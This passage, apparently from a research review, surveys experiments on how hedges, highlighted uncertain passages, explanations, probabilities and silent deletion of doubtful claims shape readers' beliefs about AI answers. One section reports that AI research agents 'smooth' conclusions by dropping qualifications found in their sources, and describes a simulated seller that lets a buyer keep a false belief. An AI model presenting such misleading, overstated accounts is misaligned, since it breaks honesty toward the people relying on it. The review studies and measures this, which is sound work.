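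No real system could place hedges this well, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose which moves to hedge. When they used the AI's own uncertainty instead, acceptance of correct moves fell by 18 points compared with the description alone, and acceptance of wrong moves fell by only 7. With about 42 people in each group, neither change was statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of hedging was much clearer, as people who saw the perfectly placed hedges were 27 points better at distinguishing right moves from wrong ones than people who saw hedges based on the AI's uncertainty.

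The AI's own uncertainty was a very poor guide to which of these moves were wrong. When the researchers used it to choose which moves to hedge, about 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% if they had chosen at random. The wording was the same in both groups and made the AI sound equally unsure, so it can't explain the difference in results.

### Why a hedge can lower confidence without improving discrimination

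Suppose, for example, that a model is right 55% of the time, that readers believe its plain answers with probability 0.85, and that a hedge lowers that probability to 0.55.

| Where the hedges go | Average belief in right answers | Average belief in wrong answers | ECE | AUC | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.338 |
| On half of all answers, at random | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.293 |
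| On every answer | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.248 |
| On 10% of right and 70% of wrong answers | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.215 |

Random hedges halve the calibration error and hedging everything removes it, but the AUC stays at 0.50 in both cases. The well-placed hedges leave some calibration error but give the best Brier score.

In general, suppose hedges appear on a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones, and each hedge lowers a reader's belief by *d*. Then

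change in the gap between average belief in right and wrong answers = d × (b − a)

and, if readers have nothing else to go on,

AUC = 0.5 + (b − a) / 2.

The second formula doesn't contain *d*, so a more forceful hedge can't make readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though it does lower their confidence further. Readers can get better at this only if the hedges are better placed.

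Steyvers and colleagues' results fit this account. When the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence, readers' average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.59 to 0.60 with ordinary ones. When the researchers selected responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, the average AUC was 0.65 to 0.69, because the same expressions of doubt now appeared more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

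The difference between *b* and *a* is limited by how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found datasets on which an AI was about equally confident in its right and wrong answers. The timing of the confidence estimate can matter too. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems had an AUC of 0.50 before it tried to solve them and 0.79 afterwards, so hedges based on the earlier estimate would have been no better placed than random ones.

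Kim and colleagues' medical experiment looks like an exception, because its hedges were random, and so gave no information about which answers were wrong, yet they still helped more on wrong answers than they hurt on right ones. The likely reason is that participants could check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Checking usually leads people to keep a correct answer and gives them a chance to reject a wrong one.

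### Explanations, sources and contradictions

If readers benefit from checking answers, making answers easier to check might help them more. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people and an imaginary model called Theta. Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta's answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither, and it was right half the time. The researchers let participants open the links but told them not to search for themselves.

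| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

When Theta gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than with its right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. Explanations increased both agreement and confidence whether Theta was right or wrong, with confidence rising by between half a point and one point on a seven-point scale. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

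Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had the option. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may also have been more careful, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The links also led to real, relevant sources, which chatbots don't always provide.

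Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. They evidently noticed some of the contradictions, but still usually agreed with the answer. The contradictions were accidental and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions could explain part of the difference. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't measure how often one would make people reject a correct answer.

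### Probabilities compared with explanations

Displaying a model's probabilities is the most direct way to show readers its confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared this with giving explanations on two kinds of problem. In one experiment, 100 students had to find the missing panel in visual patterns. In another, 80 students answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right 60% of the time, and paid students for each correct answer.

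| Problem and support | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law school questions: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law school questions: AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law school questions: expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
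| Law school questions: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Probabilities did slightly better than explanations on the visual puzzles, although the differences between kinds of support weren't statistically significant. On the law school questions, explanations did much better than probabilities, which did no better than showing the answer alone. Students who read the AI's explanations were also more accurate than the AI (72.5% against 60%), which is rare in this kind of research.

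A law school question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check an explanation against the text and find the faulty step. A reader given an explanation of Brazil's population has nothing to check it against, and can spot an error only if the explanation contradicts itself. This may be why explanations helped so much here but increased overreliance in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment.

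The quality of the probabilities also differed. On the law school questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers a very high probability, so its probabilities contained little information. The probabilities for the visual puzzles came from a specialised network and were more spread out, while the explanations in that experiment came from a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reversal could therefore be due to the task, the models or the quality of each signal, and with 20 students in each group the experiments can't separate these possibilities.

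Students didn't use all the information in the puzzle probabilities. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the students' responses, which took the AI's answer if the AI's top probability was far enough ahead of the next one and otherwise kept the student's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule is only a rough benchmark because the researchers devised it after the experiment, but the result suggests that students misjudged when to defer to the AI.

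A smaller experiment with 27 students separated the effect of an answer from the effect of its explanation. Students solved a visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation or a heatmap, and could change their minds each time. Average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation or heatmap. Average confidence on a five-point scale barely changed after the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation or heatmap, although accuracy did not improve at that step.

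Explaining why an AI is uncertain may have little effect on people's confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI expressed high certainty than when it expressed low certainty. Their confidence was the same whether or not they also saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

### Chosen error rates, fixed answers and low stakes

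In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a current chatbot would be on ordinary questions, because researchers need plenty of wrong answers to study overreliance. This may make hedging look more useful than it is in practice. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, an impersonal hedge reduced accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and increased it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, adding such hedges at random would improve accuracy overall only if the AI was wrong more than about 43% of the time. If the AI was wrong 10% of the time, they would reduce accuracy on the hedged questions by about 9 points. By the same calculation, first-person hedges would reduce it by about 2 points.

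The error rate can also change which format is best. In the experiment with Theta, sources alone gave the highest overall accuracy, 52.6%, compared with 51.5% for sources plus an explanation. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, accuracy would have been higher with sources plus an explanation (74.2%) than with sources alone (69.2%). The order switches when Theta is right about 57% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, because people would probably react differently to a more accurate system, but they show that a ranking at 50% accuracy is a poor guide to the ranking at 90%.

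Newer models' answers still warrant hedging. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time, and were more overconfident on harder questions. But when errors are this infrequent, hedges must be much better targeted at wrong answers to avoid falling mostly on correct ones.

The stakes were also low. Steyvers and colleagues paid participants a flat $5 or $8, and Kim and colleagues paid $5 in one experiment and $3.75 in the other, so careless estimates didn't reduce anyone's pay. Cohen and colleagues paid for correct answers, but students lost no more for a wrong answer than for a blank. Payments like these can hide the benefit of a good hedge, just as the marks in the ten-claim example had no value when errors did little harm.

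Participants also saw answers prepared in advance and couldn't ask the AI follow-up questions. Nearly all of the answers addressed a single question, with one hedge or probability covering the whole answer. Results may differ for longer answers, and in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), highlighting the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more.

Most importantly, people usually had no chance to learn how often the particular system was right when it hedged. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people that chance. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw an AI's guess about which colour of dot was most common, along with its confidence, and judged whether the guess was right. There were actually equal numbers of each colour, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. After each round, participants found out whether they had judged correctly.

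Participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten when the AI was overconfident, and from 62% to 88% when it was underconfident. People whose AI had neither bias reached a similar level, 86%. When the confidence scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of people never really learned to interpret the scores this way.

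People can therefore correct for a system that consistently exaggerates or understates its confidence, provided they find out when it was wrong. Outside experiments they often don't find out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that without such feedback, people trusted a consistently wrong assistant about as much as a consistently right one. Li and Steyvers' participants also had unusually informative confidence scores. Someone who used the scores perfectly would have judged 97% of the guesses correctly, far better than anyone could do with the confidence of the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested.

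## Experiments on marking uncertain passages

A hedge at the start of a long answer warns readers that something in it may be wrong, but doesn't show them where. A flag can point to the doubtful sentence or word. As with hedges, the benefit depends on whether the flags mark false claims, but it also depends on how readers interpret the unmarked text.

### Highlights in code and search

Some of the earliest experiments used computer code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues had 30 programmers each try to fix three flawed programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. One program had no highlights. In another, highlights marked the tokens (words, symbols or parts of words) that Codex had given the lowest probability when it wrote them. In the remaining program, highlights marked the tokens that programmers were most likely to change,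 based on recordings of other programmers fixing the same code. The two schemes highlighted about the same amount of text.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a 10-minute limit | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests the finished program passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | | 73.9% | 35.3% |
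| Other tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens didn't help. Programmers were significantly faster with highlights based on people's earlier corrections of the same code than with low-probability highlights, though the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. A token can have a low probability just because there were several good ways to continue. In a program that converted numbers to base 7 but wrongly added a "0" to every result, the low-probability highlights fell on correct words such as "class" and "return", while the correction-based highlights marked only the zero. But a real system will rarely have seen people correct the same text before, so the correction-based highlights had an advantage much like that of the perfectly placed hedges in the puzzle study.

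Highlights were more useful in an experiment on AI search. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first found that people relied too much on AI search when it was wrong. They then gave some people colour-coded highlights that warned of possible errors. These people caught more errors and made more accurate decisions, with no effect on other outcomes, such as speed. This is good evidence that marks can improve decisions, but it doesn't show what readers believed about the rest of the text.

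### Marks on answers, reasoning steps and words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared uncertainty marks at three levels of detail. The 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. The researchers had prepared the AI's answers in advance, and half were wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer or search Google before deciding.

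One group of 48 saw no marks. Another saw a bar showing the model's self-reported uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. The last group saw the answer's words shaded red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability.

| What the marks covered | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
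|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading the words raised agreement with the AI by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so people got no better at telling them apart. A warning should lower agreement when half the answers are wrong. Accuracy didn't improve because the gains on right answers and the losses on wrong ones cancelled out. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, shading would have raised accuracy by about five points, even though it wouldn't have helped people spot errors.

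Marks on the whole answer or on reasoning steps made people less confident in their own answers. No kind of mark significantly changed people's accuracy, the time they took or their confidence in the AI's answers.

The diagram of reasoning steps also reduced checking. People who saw it opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no marks, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking. This may have done little harm, because most of the drop in searching seems to have been on answers that were right. People with the diagram still searched the web on 33.9% of the wrong answers, but on only 15.7% of the right ones.

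The researchers think that showing uncertainty made people agree more because marks on words offer "local reassurance". If a few words are dark red and the rest are pale, the answer as a whole may look sound. The shading also used the same kind of probability that had failed to help programmers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) warns that readers can understand such marks only if they know that the marks reflect uncertainty about words, not about meaning. In a fluent but wrong answer about a disease, nearly every word may be likely given the words before it, so the false claim may contain hardly any red. Participants could also set a threshold that hid the fainter shading.

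The experiment can't test these explanations because it didn't measure people's beliefs about individual claims. The increase in agreement was also modest and one of many effects the researchers looked for, so the finding needs to be replicated.

The results also can't be attributed to the level of detail alone. The scores for the whole answer and the reasoning steps came from asking the model how uncertain it was, while the scores for words came from its word probabilities. The displays differed too, and the diagram reorganised the answer into arguments, which might have affected people even without any scores. The researchers chose these differences deliberately, arguing that each level needs its own methods and that using the same one for all of them would have produced unrealistic displays. The experiment therefore compares three realistic designs. To isolate the level of detail, researchers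 could take a single set of scores and show them by word, by sentence or as an average for the answer.

### Accurate marks that readers didn't use well

Better estimates of uncertainty may not be enough to make readers' beliefs more accurate. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) based its marks on human fact-checks, so the marks were about as accurate as they could be. The 148 participants, all employees of one company, each read four ChatGPT biographies of little-known people. On average, 43% of the claims in a biography were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

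People who saw the false parts highlighted in orange judged 66% of the statements correctly, compared with 78% both for people who saw no highlights and for those who saw the true parts highlighted in blue. The orange and no-highlight groups each had fewer than 30 people, so the difference between them could be due to chance. But the orange highlights showed no sign of helping, even though anyone who took orange to mean "false" could have judged nearly every statement from the colour alone.

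One possible reason is that the orange highlights discouraged checking. People who saw them opened the Wikipedia page 37% of the time, compared with 58% for people who saw no highlights, though this difference could also be due to chance. Participants also had to match a separate statement to the right part of a 150-word biography, and some may have remembered the claim but not its colour.

### How readers find doubtful passages

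In the first part of the *U-Lens* study, twelve people marked doubtful passages without the help of flags. Their doubts ranged from a single date to a whole passage on an unfamiliar subject. Some were about how two statements fit together. One reader noticed that an answer said something was observed in 1054 and then said it was first detected in 1968. Marks on single words would represent this doubt badly, because it is about the conflict between the two dates.

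Readers were suspicious of both exact details, such as dates, names and numbers, and vague wording. They didn't plan to check everything they doubted, and tended to skip points that mattered little or would take too long to settle.

The researchers then built a system that marks passages of different sizes, lists the most doubtful first, and explains what might be wrong with each and how to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen people used both. With each, they had to review a long answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate, and could make only five checks.

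| | Sentence labels | *U-Lens* |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Checks spent on passages with no error, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments about the checked passages | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

*U-Lens* saved time and almost eliminated wasted checks. The difference in correct judgments could be due to chance, so finding the right passages to check didn't clearly make people better at judging them. Because both displays had marks, the experiment can't show whether either was better than plain text. None of the measures counted errors that people missed, so a serious mistake in an unmarked sentence would not have lowered anyone's score.

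### What readers infer from unmarked text

Readers may assume an unmarked passage has been verified, when the system may have missed a problem. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of a tool that highlights fallacies in online texts, calls this the "implied truth effect", meaning that a warning on some content makes the rest seem more accurate than it is. One participant worried that people would assume text without highlights was fine.

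Several *U-Lens* users described something similar. One admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully, and another said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that the system hadn't marked. But the marks led a different user to spend extra time checking the unmarked text for problems when not in a hurry.

Readers can reasonably trust unmarked text a little more than the answer as a whole. Suppose 88% of a system's claims are true, as in the ten-claim example, and it wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. How much readers should trust an unmarked claim then depends on what share of the false claims the system flags.

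| False claims that get a flag | Share of flagged claims that are true | Share of unmarked claims that are true | Added to the Brier score if readers believe unmarked claims at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 94% | 0.002 |
| 30% | 71% | 90% | 0.007 |
| 10% | 88% | 88% | 0.012 |

With the best of these systems, readers should raise their belief in an unmarked claim from 0.88 to 0.94. Raising it to 0.99 increases the Brier score only slightly, but can lead to losses when errors are serious. If acting on a false claim loses 19 times as much as acting on a true one gains, the threshold for acting is 0.95. A reader who saw no flags and believed every claim at 0.88 would act on none of them. With the system in the middle row, a reader who believed the unmarked claims at 0.99 would act on them and lose an average of 0.92 per claim.

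A limited search found no experiment that measured whether marking some passages in AI answers makes readers trust the unmarked ones more. In the coding experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, programmers left 87.1% of unmarked tokens unchanged when highlights marked likely edits, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when there were no highlights. This difference doesn't establish the effect. The unmarked group excluded the tokens most in need of editing, so the rest would have been left unchanged more often anyway. Testing for the effect would have required comparing the same tokens with and without highlights elsewhere in the program. Do and Geyer asked about both marked and unmarked claims, but their orange highlights covered every false claim, so readers who saw them and took an unmarked claim as verified were right.

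Marks that make an answer look well supported can also mislead readers. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link a model's reasoning to the facts it relies on in the question. People checked answers nearly 25% faster with these highlights but were also more likely to accept wrong ones. The highlights don't show uncertainty, so this is only indirect evidence about flags that do.

One possible remedy is to mark every passage, so that readers don't have to guess about any of them. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 208 IBM employees saw answers containing deliberate errors. Some designs coloured every phrase from red to green according to how well it matched a source, and others coloured only the phrases with low scores. People preferred the version with every phrase coloured, and trusted the system 0.7 to 0.9 points more with it than with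 plain text, on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured trust, preference and how easy people found it to check the answer, but not whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

Colouring the reliable parts may also make readers trust an answer less. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), highlights showing the AI's confidence made people less willing to trust and share its answers, even when the confidence was high. Some readers may see a highlight of any colour as a warning.

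### A better test of flags

A good test would randomly assign people to read the same long answers with or without flags on uncertain passages. The flags should miss some errors, as real ones do, so that the unmarked text contains some false claims. Before anyone reads the answers, the researchers would pick true and false claims from both the marked and the unmarked passages. Once people have finished reading and checking the answers, they would give the probability that each claim is true. Asking earlier would draw their attention to those claims.

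The most important comparison is of how strongly people believe the same unflagged false claims when other passages are flagged and when none are. If the flags raise belief in those claims, readers are wrongly taking a missing flag as a sign that a claim is true. The Brier score over all the claims would show whether the improvement on flagged passages outweighs the harm on unflagged ones.

The researchers should also record how long people spend and what they check, or give everyone the same time limit. Otherwise, a format could appear to improve beliefs only because it makes people read longer. A time limit would also show how people use the time that flags save. *U-Lens* users finished 6.5 minutes sooner, and might have found errors in the unmarked text if they had spent that time reading it.

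## What readers believe when uncertain claims are left out

When an answer leaves out a doubtful claim, readers who don't notice the omission keep the belief they had before. Those who notice it, or who assume the answer is complete, may treat the omission as evidence about the claim.

Suppose a patient asks about a drug's side effects. The model gives hair loss a 60% chance of being one of them, and the system deletes the claim because it is doubtful. A patient who already gave it a 30% chance, and doesn't think about hair while reading, stays at 30%. Another patient with the same prior reasons that a real side effect would probably be on the list. If the system lists 70% of the real side effects and 5% of the suspected ones that aren't real, Bayes' rule gives

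belief after silence = (0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.12.

This inference is sound on average, because 88% of the suspected side effects missing from such lists aren't real. But it moves the patient's belief about hair loss further from 60%. The list looks the same whether the model rejected hair loss or deleted it as doubtful, so she can't know which happened without a notice of the deletion.

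### Deletion with a guarantee

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) showed how to delete claims until a chosen share of answers contains no errors. The method is based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases with known outcomes to control the error rate on new ones.

GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. It then writes five more answers to the same question, and each claim's score is the number of those answers that contain it. The researchers did this for 50 questions from each of three datasets and checked every claim by hand. For each answer, they found the lowest cut-off score at which all the remaining claims were true. With 50 checked answers and a target of 80%, the cut-off for new answers is the 41st smallest of these 50 cut-offs, because 51 × 0.80 rounds up to 41. The system deletes claims that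 score below the cut-off, and GPT-4 combines the rest into an answer.

The guarantee comes from ranking the questions by their lowest safe cut-offs. If the new question comes from the same mix as the other 50, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places, so the chance that the chosen cut-off is high enough for it is 41/51, or just over 80%.

Leaving out uncertain claims raised the share of biography answers without a false claim from about 30% to 80%, and about half of the claims remained. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose from 78% to 93%.

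The guarantee doesn't prevent the loss of useful qualifications, as one of the biographies shows. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed a blues singer, a politician, an American football player and a screenwriter, and said it couldn't tell which one the user meant. After deletion, only the blues singer remained. The remaining text is accurate, but nothing in it indicates that the name is ambiguous. The scoring method makes such losses likely, because a true qualification that appears in only one of the five extra answers gets a low score.

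The original guarantee holds only on average, so a system could meet its target overall and still do badly on one subject. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes how Cherian and colleagues extended the guarantee to hold within groups of questions, and *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the cut-off for each question. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. All of these methods need good confidence scores, as *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) stresses, because with poor scores they delete true claims along with false ones.

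A blank answer contains no errors, so it counts as a success. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied the method to two small models that look up documents in several steps. With a target of 95%, between 95.8% and 97.2% of answers were free of unsupported claims, depending on the model and dataset. But the method kept only 4% to 31% of claims, and in the worst case 90% of answers were blank. All the errors in that case must be in the other 10%, so between 29% and 43% of the answers a user would see still contained an unsupported claim. Each test used only 60 questions, so these figures are rough.

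*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) recommends reporting how many answers are blank and how many of the others are fully supported, alongside the overall rate. These counts would expose the problem, but they treat every deleted claim as an equal loss. A reader score would penalize deleting something readers already knew lightly and deleting the fact they were looking for heavily. It could also detect when the remaining claims mislead readers without the deleted ones, as long as the evaluator chose the questions before the deletion.

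### Silence as bad news

According to one economic theory, buyers should treat a seller's silence about quality as proof of the lowest quality. Suppose sellers know the quality of their product on a scale from 1 to 5 and can either prove it or say nothing. If buyers assume that silent sellers are average, those with a 4 or 5 will prove it. Buyers should then expect silent sellers to have between 1 and 3, so those with a 3 are better off proving it too. The same reasoning then applies to those with a 2, which leaves only sellers with a 1 silent.

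In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Senders who expected receivers to be trusting withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. The 2015 version of the paper reports that senders disclosed less often than theory predicts. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when information is withheld.

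This is direct evidence about people, but not about AI answers. Receivers in the game could see that the sender had stayed silent, whereas readers of a smoothly rewritten biography have no sign that a sentence is missing. Since people infer too little from silence even when it is obvious, they will probably infer even less when it is hidden. Chatbot users also rarely get the repeated feedback that might correct them.

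Readers can infer bad news from a seller's silence, because sellers stay silent when the news is bad. A deletion method removes doubtful claims whether the news is good or bad, so readers who learned to treat every gap as bad news would be wrong whenever a system had deleted a doubtful benefit.

### True statements that leave false impressions

Leaving out uncertain claims can also change what the remaining text implies. In the conspiracy theory experiment described earlier, mostly accurate but selective arguments moved people's beliefs in the wrong direction. Most other work on the problem uses simulated readers or annotators who judge what a reader would think.

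Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, score a seller's conversation with a simulated house buyer using a measure called belief misalignment. Their formal model assumes a naive buyer who assigns high probability to anything the seller states but learns nothing from silence. A seller can therefore let the buyer go on believing in a garage that doesn't exist without affecting the score. Some philosophers cited in the paper would call this deception.

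The score had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of deceptiveness, only slightly higher than the 0.74 for a measure of how far the buyer's beliefs moved in either direction. The raters judged only how deceptive a conversation was, and nobody measured whether real buyers would have formed the same beliefs as the simulated buyer.

*RCMN* is a dataset of 2,216 public statements, most of them misleading, taken from fact-checking articles. Among statements with an identified problem, the main one was omission or selective presentation in 17.6% of cases and fabrication in 16.1%. For example, one post accurately reports that a measure of poverty fell under Trump and rose under Biden, but leaves out the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes, which encourages readers to credit Trump and blame Biden. A language model proposed what a reader would probably conclude from each statement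 and human annotators checked it, so the dataset records expert guesses about readers. It also doesn't measure how common such omissions are in AI answers, because fact-checkers choose suspicious statements and politicians made 44% of those in the dataset.

When AI models combine many sources into a research report, they often leave out qualifications. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole supports only a weaker or narrower one. For example, one report advised that when AI systems learn new tasks, their old knowledge should be protected softly, "not permanently frozen", although the report's sources contained evidence that freezing works.

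To measure this, one model searches the cited documents for support and another searches for exceptions and limits. A judge model then compares the conclusion with everything they found and rates the smoothing from 1 to 5. Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of the conclusions from two GPT-5.6 models scored 3 or more, the study's threshold for materially misleading. The figure was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. In a sample of the judge's scores of 3 or more, a human annotator agreed with only 62%, so individual ratings are open to dispute.

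The models often had not read the qualifications in their sources, because they relied on search excerpts for most of the pages they cited. GPT Luna opened 19% of its cited pages, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. The researchers therefore tried giving the models the full pages, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both.

| What the model received | Conclusions scoring 3 or more, GPT Luna | Conclusions scoring 3 or more, Claude Sonnet 5 |
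|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full pages | 23% | 51% |
| Full pages and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Using both removed more than half of the smoothing but made the reports 30% to 40% longer. The study didn't test readers, so it can't show whether they would notice the restored qualifications or skim past them.

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested language models as readers, rather than people. They asked six small and medium-sized open models multiple-choice questions, such as what California's minimum wage was on January 1, 2015. Before answering, a model sometimes saw a true statement about the wrong year, place or person, such as the wage in 2016. The researchers looked at questions that the model had answered correctly on its own.

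| What the model saw | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| True statement that doesn't apply | 29.3% |
| False statement about the right case | 75.4% |
| Statement that doesn't apply, plus the correct one | 0.9% |
| False statement, plus the correct one | 21.0% |

The average for inapplicable statements is high partly because of one model, OLMo-2-13B, which switched 72.8% of the time. The other five switched between 16% and 26% of the time.

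The third row is the most relevant to deleting uncertain claims. Suppose an answer gives the 2015 wage with 60% confidence and the 2016 wage with 95% confidence. Deleting the 2015 figure raises the answer's expected precision, but it leaves a reader who needs the 2015 wage with only the 2016 figure. In the experiment, that difference raised the error rate from about 1% to 29%.

People may make this mistake more or less often than these models. The models' answers also depended heavily on their instructions. When told to use only statements that applied to the question, the models chose the misleading answer half as often (15.1%), but mostly because they stopped answering. Their share of correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. The prompt given to a simulated reader could therefore determine how harmful an omission appears.

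### The closest experiment with people

The most useful experiment would give people the same answer with its uncertain claims deleted silently, deleted with a notice, hedged or stated plainly, and then ask what they believe. No study appears to have compared all four. Do and Geyer came closest in the experiment with ChatGPT biographies, where highlighting the false parts in orange didn't help. Two other groups read biographies with the false parts removed. One group saw "[..]" in place of each false part, and the other saw vaguer wording, such as "moving to another country in the 1950s" instead of "moving to Paris in 1950".

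| How the biography treated false claims | Statements judged correctly | Trust in the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | 78% | 3.22 |
| Highlighted in orange | 66% | 3.23 |
| Deleted, with "[..]" | 86% | 3.87 |
| Made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

People judged significantly more statements correctly when claims were deleted or worded vaguely than when they were highlighted in orange. The differences from the plain version could be due to chance. People also trusted the system more when it hid the false claims. Despite the marks, they didn't rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete.

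These results probably overstate the benefits of deletion. The researchers used human fact-checks to decide what to delete, and the test statements came from the original biography. A participant who accepted a statement if it was in the text and rejected it otherwise would have been right nearly every time. A real system also deletes true claims. If it deletes claims with a 60% chance of being true, someone who rejects everything missing from the text will be wrong about 60% of the deleted claims. Some errors would also remain in the text, so readers' extra trust in it would be less justified.

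A fuller experiment would delete claims according to a model's confidence and ask readers how probable each claim is, instead of whether it is correct or incorrect. It would also need a group that answers the questions without reading about the subject, to measure prior beliefs. If readers hold the same beliefs as this group after claims are silently deleted, they have inferred nothing from the omissions. If they are less confident in the deleted claims than this group, they are treating silence as evidence against those claims. Some questions should cover conclusions that the remaining text suggests, such as whether there is only one notable John Estes.

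The wording of the notice that marks an omitted claim also needs testing. Readers who see "[..]" know that something is missing but not what, so they can't tell which of their beliefs to question. A notice such as "the place of his death is uncertain" identifies what is missing, and differs from a hedge such as "he possibly died in Rome" only in leaving out the model's best guess. Comparing the two would show whether the guess itself makes readers' beliefs more accurate.

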